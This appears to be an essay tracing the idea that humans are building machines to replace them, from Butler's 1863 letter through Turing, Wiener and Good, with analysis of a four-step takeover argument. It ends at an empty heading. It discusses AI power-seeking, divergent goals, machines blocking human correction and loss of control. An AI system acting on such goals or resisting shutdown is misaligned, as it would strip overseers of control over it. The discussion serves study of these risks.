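# The idea that humans are building machines that will replace them: its history and its rise to public attention

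## What "replacement" means and how the argument for it runs

Humans decide most of what happens on Earth, including which forests stand, which animals live and in what numbers, and what gets built where, because they plan, invent and cooperate better than any other animal. Over the years, a small number of writers and scientists have argued that people are building machines that will one day plan, invent and cooperate better than humans, and that the machines will then make these decisions. Samuel Butler made the argument in a newspaper letter in 1863, long before computers existed. Today the argument is about artificial intelligence (AI).

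*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a survey of writing about machines that evolve and reproduce, found that the most prominent fear was that machines might displace humankind as the dominant intelligent species. Brown's news report *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026) said that people in the AI industry think AI could kill the entire human species within the decade. Displacing humans is different from killing them, and an argument that machines will do one may give little support to the claim that they will do the other.

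### Replacement, extinction, disempowerment and lost jobs

Replacement means that machines take over from humans as the beings that decide what happens on Earth, whether or not humans die out. Three imagined futures show what does and doesn't count as replacement.

Machines could replace humans without killing anyone. In this form of replacement, called disempowerment, humans survive but no longer decide their own future. If machines ran the world well, people would have good food, housing and medicine. They might even hold elections, but the results would change nothing important, because machines would decide what gets built and how many people there will be.

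Suppose instead that machines kill every human with an engineered disease, then stop working within weeks because nobody is left to run the power stations. Humans would be extinct but not replaced, since nothing would have taken their place.

Or suppose an economy runs without human labour. Robots farm and build, software keeps the accounts, and citizens live on a dividend. A human government, which the citizens can vote out, sets the rules for the machines and can change them. Humans could therefore lose all their jobs and still be the ones who decide, though it is unclear how long such a government would keep control.

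The word "replacement" is ambiguous, because some writers use it for roughly this last case. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses "replacement doctrine" for the view that AI will take over some or nearly all human work while people remain as owners and consumers, so a believer in it does not expect machines to take humanity's place. The paper contrasts this with an "extinction doctrine", in which humanity dies out or permanently loses power.

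Disempowerment also takes different forms. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes domination, where machines hold illegitimate power over people, from incapacitation, where people lose the ability to get food and shelter or build a decent life, and from disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Disenfranchisement is closest to replacement, and people in the comfortable world described above are largely disenfranchised but not incapacitated. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a grim extreme called absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich on paper.

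*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both their influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of regaining it. People who hand decisions to machines but can still take them back are not yet permanently disempowered.

The claim that AI will cause human extinction needs its own argument, which is hard to make. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, described how his team examined whether an AI bent on killing everyone could succeed. Firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team did find methods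 that could work, using a combination of pathogens or secretly manufacturing very powerful greenhouse gases, but judged each of them immensely hard to carry out. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* answers that an AI would not need to hurry, because once humans have lost control they will probably not regain it. That reply has force, but it makes the argument depend more on the loss of control than on the difficulty of killing everyone. Vermeer's numbers also don't count against replacement itself, since humans could survive in large numbers and still be powerless.

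Authors draw these lines in different places, which matters when they estimate the probability of "doom". *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), counts humanity as failing to survive if it goes extinct, if its population falls drastically for thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. This definition of failure excludes the case where machines hold political control but allow people a good deal of personal freedom, so the comfortable world could count as survival.

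### In what sense a species

Some writers call the machines a successor species, meaning a new kind of being that follows humanity. A few take the phrase literally. *Darwin Turing Dawkins* (2024) adds computers to the tree of life as a new branch dating from 15 February 1946, and calls them humanity's unlikely offspring.

Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) explains that evolution can work without DNA or cells, on any information that gets copied with variations, provided some variants do better than others. Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary and two partner institutions argued in April 2026 that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge.

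But members of an animal species inherit genes and usually interbreed, and AI models do neither. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) points out that heritable variation is not naturally present in modern AI, and that models do not typically produce offspring by combining their parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry discusses a distinction between breeder scenarios, in which humans choose the criteria and control reproduction, as with dogs, and ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without them, as with wolves. He counts the evolutionary methods developers now use as closer to breeder scenarios.

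"Species" is therefore an analogy, and the argument for replacement does not depend on it. A single system, or a million identical copies of one, could take over decision-making from humans without being a species by any biologist's definition.

### The four-step argument

In its common form the argument runs like this:

1. Capability: machines can come to exceed human ability.
2. Independence: they can maintain, copy and improve themselves without us.
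3. Control: the more capable party ends up deciding what happens to both, as humans now decide what happens to gorillas.
4. Divergence: what the machines do with that power does not preserve our place.

Other authors divide the argument differently. Cappelen and colleagues use two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Dung, 2024) has four. One is a claim about people, that if it is possible to build AI that could disempower humanity, someone will build it, because of the incentives and the difficulty of agreeing not to. The four steps above assume that building continues, so the argument would not go through under an effective worldwide ban.

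Writers often describe capability in terms of superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. A machine that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. One way superintelligence might arise is through feedback, in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which then help design even better ones.

The idea of a mind far more intelligent than ours may not make sense, because intelligence may be a bundle of separate capacities (learning, language, reasoning and so on) with no overall scale for ranking minds. Cappelen and colleagues describe this objection and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reply, which is to imagine a mind that has ordinary human thoughts a trillion times faster. They also think the argument doesn't need such a mind, since millions of machines of roughly human ability, in charge of much of the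 economy and the weapons, could be dangerous through sheer numbers. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* makes the same case, that AIs no smarter than people could come to outnumber them and control more resources. This weaker version of the capability step is much harder to deny.

Independence is the step with the most concrete test. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need robots as well as software, to repair power plants, mine quartz, make silicon wafers and etch chips. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra considers this more likely than not within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median estimate of fifty years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

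Much of their disagreement is about where the bottleneck lies. Cotra thinks that today's humanoid robots mainly lack good enough brains, which progress in AI will provide. Lee argues that the human hand is very hard to match, and that a robot that has to go back to the factory every week isn't economical. He adds that a lot of know-how isn't written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such tasks because doing so is profitable, or that AI will work them out by trial and error. She guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the current AI population, and would like somebody to track the number as it falls.

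How much independence matters depends on the outcome. Machines that killed everyone before they could do without people would, as Cotra says, be taking themselves down too, which is the second of the three futures above. But she thinks AI systems might hold robust control while people still did key physical jobs. Lee can picture a society of humans with cameras and earpieces doing as an AI tells them, though he hopes they would not put up with it. Replacement by disempowerment could therefore happen before machines became independent, or without their ever doing so.

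Bales points out that the quick version of the control step misses the difference between illegitimate power *over* people, which is always at their expense, and power *to* do things, which need not be. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gains wealth and influence while other people gain health. The usual reasons for expecting AI to gain power concern power to do things. To conclude that humans will become powerless, one has to add that machines will take scarce resources that people need, reshape the world in ways that shut people out, or find it worthwhile to dominate them.

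Domination might not be worthwhile, because force provokes retaliation and trade may be an easier way to get human labour. Bales also points out that weak machines could not dominate us, while very strong ones would have little reason to, since they would have little use for our work and little to fear from our anger. Only machines of intermediate strength might have both the ability and these reasons to dominate us, and it is unclear whether such a level of strength exists. Very strong machines could still ruin things for people by changing the world for other purposes, but that claim needs a separate argument.

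In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define being in control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that AI could disrupt that ability without gaining any control itself. Humanity would then lose its position without having a successor.

Alignment is the attempt to prevent divergence by making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers, or humanity, intend. If it succeeds, and the intention is that humans stay in charge, even superintelligent machines would leave them in charge. Cotra separates divergence from control in passing when she writes that AI systems could trivially take over a world with fully automated armies "if they wanted to".

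The standard explanation for why they would is that money, resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals might all seek them, and people might be in the way. This argument does not assume that the systems hate people. Bales thinks a lot depends on how broad the goals are. A system told to make money, with no limit on how much or by when, has a reason to keep acquiring more, unlike one told to advise on a single share trade within the next minute. He considers it an open empirical question whether training will produce systems with broad goals, but guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. Boudry goes further, answering the title question of *What Does AI Want?* with "nothing much".

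Someone can accept any three of the steps and reject the fourth, but the argument needs all four, at least where the machines are to outlast us. Because the probabilities multiply, a person who gives each step a 90 per cent chance, supposing the earlier ones hold, arrives at about 66 per cent for the whole argument, while a person who gives each step 50 per cent arrives at about 6 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues instead ask what would save humanity. They find four main possibilities: a scientific barrier, a ban, aligned goals, or reliable detection and shutdown of dangerous systems. They argue that each has serious problems, so anyone who dismisses the risk must be very confident in at least one of them.

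### Prediction and verdict

The four steps amount to a prediction of replacement, and whether replacement would be bad is a separate judgement. Bales deliberately leaves that judgement aside, noting that a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society differs from the loss of democratic control. Some people accept the prediction and welcome it, a position now known as successionism. Torres (2026) insists in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that others also want successors, but want them to be transformed humans.

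The *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* sorts reasons for not worrying by the point at which each departs from the usual argument, and it covers both kinds of dissent. "Fizzlers", "how-skeptics", "why-skeptics" and "solvabilists" reject some part of the prediction, while "anthropociders" reject the verdict that replacement would be bad.

The verdict can affect what counts as a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki class human extinction as existential because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects, and they grant that anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would have to revise the classification. Two people could therefore agree on every event in a forecast, including human extinction, and still disagree about whether humanity's future had been lost.

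## Samuel Butler's letter of 1863 and other Victorian versions

In his 1844 novel *Coningsby*, the future British prime minister Benjamin Disraeli had his narrator marvel at "machines making machines" in the factories of Manchester. Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The next year, his American friend Asa Gray explained natural selection to magazine readers by comparing it to boatbuilding. Builders try small changes, keep the boats that suit each purpose and let the rest go out of use. If boats could breed, Gray added, the changes would pass to their offspring. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, calls this perhaps the first published comparison between evolution and technology.

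Samuel Butler used evolution to ask where machines were heading, whereas Gray had used machines to explain evolution. Butler was a Cambridge graduate who decided not to follow his father into the clergy and sailed for New Zealand in 1859 to farm sheep. He read Darwin there and defended him in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. On 13 June 1863 it printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines", which he signed "Cellarius". The full text is in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a collection of Butler's New Zealand writings.

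### The argument of the letter

Butler begins by observing that people had gone from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, in a short time, while animals and plants had barely changed. He proposes that machines are a new kingdom of life, following the vegetable and animal kingdoms.

Butler then argues that machines develop through a process like natural selection, because people keep the designs that are useful to them and drop the others. He says the watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. He also finds useless leftover organs in machines, such as the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe. The knob is what remains of the broad, flat base on early pipes, which let a smoker rest the hot bowl on a table without marking it.

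People are also giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler thinks will be to them what intellect has been to us. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he writes. Over the ages, humans will become inferior to machines in both power and self-control, since machines will feel no jealousy, greed or ambition. Man will then be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

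Butler's argument has gaps. The speed of mechanical progress is evidence of how fast people can improve machines, but it is little evidence of whether machines could improve themselves. The comparison with natural selection has a similar problem. If people choose which machines survive, they are breeders, in Boudry's sense, and breeders who select for usefulness would expect useful machines. Butler doesn't explain in the 1863 letter why a breed that people keep for its services should end up ruling them.

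### Why the machines would treat us kindly

Butler expects domesticated humans to be better off than wild ones, mainly because machines will need people to build new machines, fuel them, repair them and turn dead ones into new ones. He compares this to human dependence on animals. If every animal in Great Britain except humans died and all foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be fearful, and Butler thinks machines would be as badly off, or worse, if humanity disappeared. Humans and machines therefore have a reason to look after each other.

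This protection lasts only as long as machines need us. Butler says that machines depend on us to reproduce until their own "reproductive organs" develop, and he admits that this may happen, because people want it to. He writes that nothing would please them more than "a fertile union between two steam engines". Machines already help to make machines, though he thinks mechanical courtship is still very remote.

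Even while it lasts, mutual dependence guarantees less than Butler suggests. A sheep farmer needs sheep, so he keeps the flock going, but he also decides how many there are, which of them breed and when each one dies. Butler notes that machines would have no use for our meat, which removes one reason to kill us, but they could need human labour and still need far fewer humans than there are now. Dependence gives the stronger party a reason to keep some of the weaker party alive and fit for work, but no reason to let them decide anything.

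Butler seems to regard even comfortable servitude as unacceptable. After promising his readers that the machines will be kind masters, he calls for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he argues, the objection proves that the damage is already done and that we are "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage".

Butler's twist is clever, but it confuses depending on a thing with obeying it. People could not give up wheat either, but they don't obey it. They might also be unable to destroy the machines because they cannot agree with one another, which is the difficulty in Dung's premise about incentives. Still, Butler recognized the important fact that people who rely on a technology to stay alive cannot simply switch it off when they come to dislike where it is going.

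### Machines as limbs

Two years later, after returning to England, Butler argued the opposite in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly "drunken night thoughts"), an essay that *The Press* printed on 29 July 1865. It opens with a glass of hot whisky, but Butler admitted that he drank tea while writing it in a covering note he sent to the paper, part of which appears in *The Germs of Erewhon and of Life and Habit*.

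Butler now says it is a mistake to treat machines as creatures and expect them to triumph over mankind, as "a previous correspondent" (Butler himself) had done. He calls machines "extra-corporaneous limbs", additions to the human body that people keep outside it. In his account, an ape that learned to carry a stick had in effect grown a longer arm. An umbrella is an organ for keeping dry, a pocket-book holds part of its owner's memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. He thinks bees have hardly changed over the centuries because they never learned to add limbs in this way.

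If machines are limbs, they cannot replace humanity any more than a hand can replace its owner, and every gain in mechanical power is a gain in human power. But the gains may be very unequal, and the conflict Butler describes here is between people who have many of these limbs and people who have few. He says, half joking, that rich and poor now differ more in physical organisation than the so-called races of mankind do, because a rich man can attach a steamship to himself and a poor man can't.

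The two views differ on who directs the machine. An umbrella does only what its owner makes it do, so it fits the comparison with a limb very well. Self-regulating machines fit it badly, because a limb doesn't choose its own movements. Their self-regulation worried Butler in 1863, but he hardly mentions it in 1865. The extension view therefore works well for machines that people control, but it can't show that people will go on controlling them.

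### The market in *Erewhon*

In the 1901 preface to his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler recalled that he had expanded the letter for a London paper, *The Reasoner*, in July 1865, and then rewritten it for the novel. The novel's narrator finds a hidden country whose people are horrified by his pocket watch. Long ago they had destroyed their advanced machinery, after one of their philosophers had written a treatise against it. Three chapters, "The Book of the Machines", quote the treatise at length.

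The treatise explains how servants could become masters, which the letter had left out. People profit from better machines, so they spend "an incalculable amount of labour and time and thought" on producing them, and each improvement passes into the next design. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* describes this as humans and machines evolving together, driven by market economics. No machine has to plan anything, and each purchase can leave its buyer richer while all the purchases together leave humanity unable to do without machines. The philosopher compares the machines to parasites that have fed on "man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". Writers on AI and evolution have since made similar arguments.

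*Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'* (Atmore, 2014) sets out how the dependence between people and machines becomes one-sided. At first they need each other, like a body and the useful parasites inside it. People then come to rely on machines so heavily that they would be "extinct in six weeks" without them, while machines become more autonomous. In the end humans survive only because the machines tolerate them. Butler's philosopher thinks this is already visible in the many stokers, miners and coal merchants who keep steam engines fed.

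He also has a better answer about reproduction. No single machine needs to copy itself, because machines already make other machines, and many living things reproduce with outside help. Flowers need bees, and only some of the ants in a colony breed. This makes machine reproduction seem much less remote than two steam engines mating. But if humans are the bees, machines still need humans in order to reproduce, so they still have the old reason to treat humans kindly.

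Some Erewhonians are content with that. They say the change will be so gradual that nobody will feel insulted, and that people will be happy as long as they are "in any way profitable to the machines". The philosopher doesn't dispute their forecast, but he replies that the thought of being superseded horrifies him, just as he would be horrified to learn that his remote ancestors were not human. Butler believed Darwin and knew that they were not, so this reply is hard to read as entirely serious.

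The philosopher also admits that suddenly taking away steam power would be like doubling the population without any more food. The choice is therefore between great suffering now and gradual defeat later, and in the novel the country chooses to suffer now.

### What Butler argues and what he assumes

Butler argues mostly by extrapolation that machines will become more capable. In *Erewhon* he adds that someone who saw the Earth when it was hot and lifeless would have wrongly thought it impossible for conscious creatures to appear there, so we should not be confident that machines can never become conscious. This is a fair warning against ruling out conscious machines, but it gives no reason to expect them.

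Butler thinks machines could become independent of people, but his argument doesn't depend on this, because he expects them to rule while people are still building and feeding them. Cotra also thinks AI could rule while it still depends on people.

Butler's argument is weakest on the question of control. His evidence is that more and more people spend their lives tending machines. But a stoker shovels coal because an employer pays him to, and if the engine stops being profitable, the employer will scrap it. Butler is describing people who serve other people by means of machines. For machines to rule, they would have to start making the decisions, and he mostly assumes that they will.

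Butler is unusual on the question of whether the machines' aims would diverge from ours. He argues that they will not harm us and assumes that they will keep their supremacy, but he never says what they would want to do with it. The machines in the 1863 letter have no ambition or wants, which makes them pleasant masters but does not explain why they would rule.

### Was he making fun of Darwin?

Several reviewers of *Erewhon* thought that the chapters on machines were meant to ridicule Darwin's theory. Butler denied this in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872. He called the idea that machines would supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and said that he had first developed it "for mere fun". In the novel, he explained, he had wanted to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd claim plausible. He said his target was "Butler's analogy", which according to the editors'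 notes to the letter was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736). In that book, Joseph Butler argued from likenesses between nature and the Bible's account of divine government that God was the author of both. Samuel Butler repeated his denial publicly in a preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, and wrote to Darwin on 30 May 1872 that the preface made clear he had "intended no villainy by the machines".

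Butler admired Darwin and had an obvious motive to reassure him, but the earlier evidence supports him too. Darwin had praised the "clear and accurate" account of his theory in Butler's newspaper dialogue of 1862 and tried to get an English magazine to reprint it. Kerrigan (2011), in *Samuel Butler and the Rhetoric of Development*, thinks it unlikely that Butler meant to satirise evolution, but notes that critics keep reviving the charge. Atmore partly agrees with these critics. He thinks one target was Darwin's habit of sliding between natural selection and deliberate selection by breeders, but he finds the book less critical of Darwin than is commonly supposed. Butler's real quarrel with Darwin came years after the letter.

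Butler probably wasn't attacking Darwin, and he probably didn't believe that machines would take over, at least by 1872. His intentions don't settle whether the argument is good. His complaint about analogies weakens the parts that treat machines as animals, such as the kingdoms of life and the engines' love affairs. It has much less force against the claims that people cannot easily give up machines that feed them and that whoever builds better ones profits, because neither claim requires a machine to resemble an animal.

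### Marshall's learning machine

Butler said almost nothing about how a machine could think. In about 1867, Alfred Marshall, who later helped found neoclassical economics, described a mechanism for this in a paper called "Ye Machine". He wanted to know how much of the mind could be explained mechanically.

*Babbage Meets Darwin* describes Marshall's design. The machine contains many wheels. When two turn together, the machine links them with a loose band, which tightens each time they turn together again. Later, when one wheel turns, the other tends to turn with it. The machine thereby learns that two things go together, much as a person who has often seen lightning before thunder comes to expect the thunder. It also learns from the good and bad results of its actions. Marshall then adds a second layer of machinery, which he calls the cerebrum, so that the machine can work through sequences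 of future events before it acts. He thinks such a machine could learn language, arithmetic and some natural science.

Marshall also lets the machine make others like itself, with slight accidental differences. The copies that best suit their surroundings will find fuel most easily and run longest, so natural selection will operate without any human choosing. This account is closer to Darwin than Butler's letter is, and such a machine would meet the independence step if anyone could build it. Marshall supposes that a very powerful machine might discover laws of nature unknown to us and dig its own coal where nobody had thought to look.

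He thought natural selection might also give the machines sympathy and moral character, which would help them cooperate. Such machines could be safer for people than ruthless competitors, but sympathy that evolved because it helped machines work together would not necessarily extend to people.

### Eliot's unconscious successors

George Eliot put the limb view and the replacement view into one conversation in "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). The narrator has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the bad ones, and he wonders whether steel creatures will one day supersede us. His friend Trost dismisses the idea, arguing that machines are extensions of the human body, that they need people to build and tend them, and that they will cease when we do.

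The narrator uses Trost's own belief in progress to answer him. If better machines need less and less tending, they may eventually supply, repair and reproduce themselves. By then people will have had so little to do that most of them will have become "pale, pulpy, and cretinous", and the cleverest will have worn themselves out trying to follow the machines' discoveries. Natural selection will then eliminate them. Eliot's narrator imagines humans going extinct without any war, whereas Butler in 1863 imagined them living on as the machines' contented servants.

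His other addition is the narrator's suggestion that the successors might have no experiences at all. The machines in Butler's letter, by contrast, have minds in "perpetual calm". On the narrator's view, consciousness is an "idle parasite" that contributes nothing to what we do, so machines could do all of it better without feeling anything. They might hold "mute discussions", with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence".

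An unconscious machine can out-compete people as well as a conscious one can, but whether the machines are conscious matters greatly to whether anyone should be consoled by having successors. Someone might accept the end of humanity if happier and wiser beings came next, but a planet of machines that feel nothing is much harder to welcome. However, the narrator gives little reason to think the successors would be unconscious, and he ends by saying that nobody really holds these ideas.

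Butler complained that Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. She may have, but she had also read Darwin within days of publication, knew him personally, and lived with George Henry Lewes, who was writing about whether animals are machines. *Babbage Meets Darwin* concludes that she could have reached the idea without Butler.

### Who read them

Few people read Butler's letter when it appeared. *The Press* was two years old and served a small colonial settlement. *Erewhon* did better, but its first printing was only about a thousand copies, according to Kerrigan. Butler had published it anonymously, and many readers took it for a sequel to *The Coming Race*, a popular novel by Edward Bulwer-Lytton. Sales fell by 90 per cent when they learned that Butler had written it.

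Marshall's audience was even smaller. He read "Ye Machine" to the Grote Club, a Cambridge discussion society whose members included the philosopher Henry Sidgwick and the logician John Venn. The paper first appeared in print in 1994. Eliot was famous, but she gave the subject only a few pages near the end of a book of essays. When *The Press* reprinted Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* in 1935, it presented the letter as an early version of *Erewhon*. *Erewhon* kept the argument in circulation, and Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited the novel in 1951.

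## Turing, Wiener and Good: the argument enters computer science

### Turing's talk

Turing cited *Erewhon* in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk he gave on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. A few electronic computers existed by then, and Turing worked with one at the University of Manchester. He wanted to build a machine that would start out like a child and learn from experience, so that nobody would have to write down everything it needed to know.

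Turing asks his listeners to assume that intelligent machines are possible and considers what would follow. He thinks the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could get cleverer by talking to one another. He concludes that sooner or later we should "expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*.

Turing's two reasons support each other. Human experts spend decades learning a subject, pass some of it on to their students, and die. Machines could keep everything they learned and share it, so they could go on improving long after the best human had stopped. Together they make a stronger case than any of Butler's reasons for expecting machines to become more capable than people, because they don't depend on comparing machines with animals.

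But Turing's argument doesn't explain why machines would take control. Learning and talking to each other could make them more intelligent without putting them in charge. They would also have to want control, or people would have to hand decisions over to them, and Turing doesn't argue that either would happen. In another 1951 broadcast, "Can Digital Computers Think?", he said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, humans would feel greatly humbled as a species.

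Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant his vision of machines taking control, a dispute Gonçalves reviews in *Irony with a Point* (2023). Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called the vision "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot sees "gentle mockery" of people who panic about machines, though she grants that the humour had a serious side. Gonçalves reads it as satire aimed at intellectuals. Turing said in the talk that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, and he had written in 1948 that they had more to lose than other people. On this reading, he hoped that machines would turn intellectual work into ordinary work and so spread power more widely.

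Gonçalves has the better case. He finds the same argument in Turing's writings and letters every year from 1947 to 1951, which would be unlikely if Turing meant it only as a joke. Turing could also have been teasing professors while sincerely expecting machines to overtake them. He said that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium, and called it "remote but not astronomically remote".

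People already disagreed during Turing's lifetime about how serious he was. In June 1949 he told *The Times* that he saw no reason why a machine should not eventually compete with the human intellect on equal terms, and added that another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. The *British Medical Journal* supposed that he was not being very serious. Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, took him seriously and wrote to *The Times* to urge "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. His letter mentioned Butler's Erewhonians, who feared hostile machines.

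### Wiener and the badly stated purpose

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) defended Butler against people who dismissed his prediction. These critics assumed that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it, and inferred that machines must always remain subject to their makers.

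Wiener's counterexample is a program that plays draughts. The simplest kind gives fixed weights to things like the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews its past games from time to time and changes the weights to fit the games it won. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat the person who wrote it. He says that it thereby escapes its maker's complete control. This is true only in a limited sense, because the programmer can no longer predict the program's moves or beat it, but can still switch it off.

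Wiener's argument about speed is stronger. He says we may be able to understand anything a machine does, but only long after it has finished. People might therefore have an off switch and not know until too late that they should use it. Similarly, a driver who takes too long to notice a wall will hit it, however good the brakes are. Wiener compares this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he falls over because he can't sense his body's position.

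A machine's speed is most dangerous when people have given it the wrong purpose. Wiener imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also cites the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy makes a broom carry water and almost drowns because he can't stop it. Wiener concludes that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, the purpose we give it has to be what we really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

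Butler never said why the machines' aims would differ from ours. They could differ simply because somebody left something out of the instructions, even if the machine didn't hate people, had no ambitions of its own and wasn't very intelligent.

But the bottle factory's failure is far from machines replacing humans. The owner loses his money and finds out why, and somebody else programs the next factory better. A mistake like this could lead to replacement only if it were impossible to undo, or if the machine prevented people from undoing it. Wiener's example of an irreversible mistake is a nuclear war run by a machine that has learned from war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country. Such a war could kill a great many people, but it wouldn't leave machines in charge.

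Wiener also argued that machines could gain control through their intelligence. We want a slave to be both clever enough to help us and obedient, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters, and that Butler's catastrophe comes nearer as machines operate at a higher level. The comparison shows less than Wiener suggested, because a Greek slave had his own wishes before anyone enslaved him, while a machine's makers have at least some influence over its aims. Wiener also thought that the brain would remain better than machines at some level of thinking for a long time.

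### Good's argument, premise by premise

I. J. Good, a British statistician, had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, and the two had talked about intelligent machines. His short 1962 essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, already contained the main idea. He thought that if we could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, we could probably build one with that of a human baby for many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more money. He predicted that we could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a better one, and that there would be "an explosive development in science".

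In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) put this argument into one paragraph that people have quoted ever since. He begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", roughly what people now call superintelligence.

His next premise is that designing machines is an intellectual activity. By definition, then, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any human designer. So far the argument is hard to fault, though most of its conclusion is already contained in the definition.

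Good then says that such a machine could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind. This doesn't follow from the premises alone, because a machine could be a better designer than any human and still be unable to design something better than itself. Also, no single person designs a computer, so a machine could surpass every individual engineer and still do worse than a company with ten thousand of them, unless people ran many copies of it.

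Good gives a partial answer elsewhere in the paper. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost. It is plausible that nothing special stops machines at the human level, since human brains had to fit inside skulls and computers don't. This is a reason to expect machines to surpass human intelligence, but an intelligence explosion also requires them to keep improving after that.

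Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. People who quote Good often leave out the proviso, as the filmmaker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The proviso has its own difficulty, because we could rely on the machine's advice about controlling it only if it was already honest with us, so we would need a lot of control before we asked.

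His 1962 essay touches on the same problem from the machine's side. He says a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one. He suggests letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

### What the explosion depends on

Suppose the first machine able to design its own successor scores 100 on some scale of ability, and its successor scores 110, a gain of 10. If each later gain is 1.5 times the one before, the gains are 10, 15, 22.5 and so on. If each is half the one before, they are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on.

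| Generation | Ability if the multiple is 1.5 | Ability if the multiple is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 125 | 115 |
| 3 | 147.5 | 117.5 |
| 5 | 231.9 | 119.4 |
| 10 | 1,233 | 119.98 |

In both cases every machine designs a better machine, as Good says, but ability grows without limit in one and never reaches 120 in the other. We can't determine from his premises which case we are in.

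If each gain is *r* times the one before, ability after *n* generations is 100 + 10(*r*ⁿ − 1)/(*r* − 1). When *r* is below one, ability approaches a ceiling of 100 + 10/(1 − *r*). This ceiling is 200 when *r* is 0.9 and 1,100 when *r* is 0.99, so machines could end up far beyond people even if the gains shrink every time.

The table counts generations, but the speed of an explosion also depends on how long each generation takes. If each took ten years, the machines in the middle column would need a century to become about twelve times as able as the first. Machines that think faster may shorten the wait, but building the chips would still take time. The multiple would also change from one generation to the next. It might stay above one while there are easy improvements to find, then fall below one when they run out. Ability would then rise quickly and level off, and it would matter at what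 level.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

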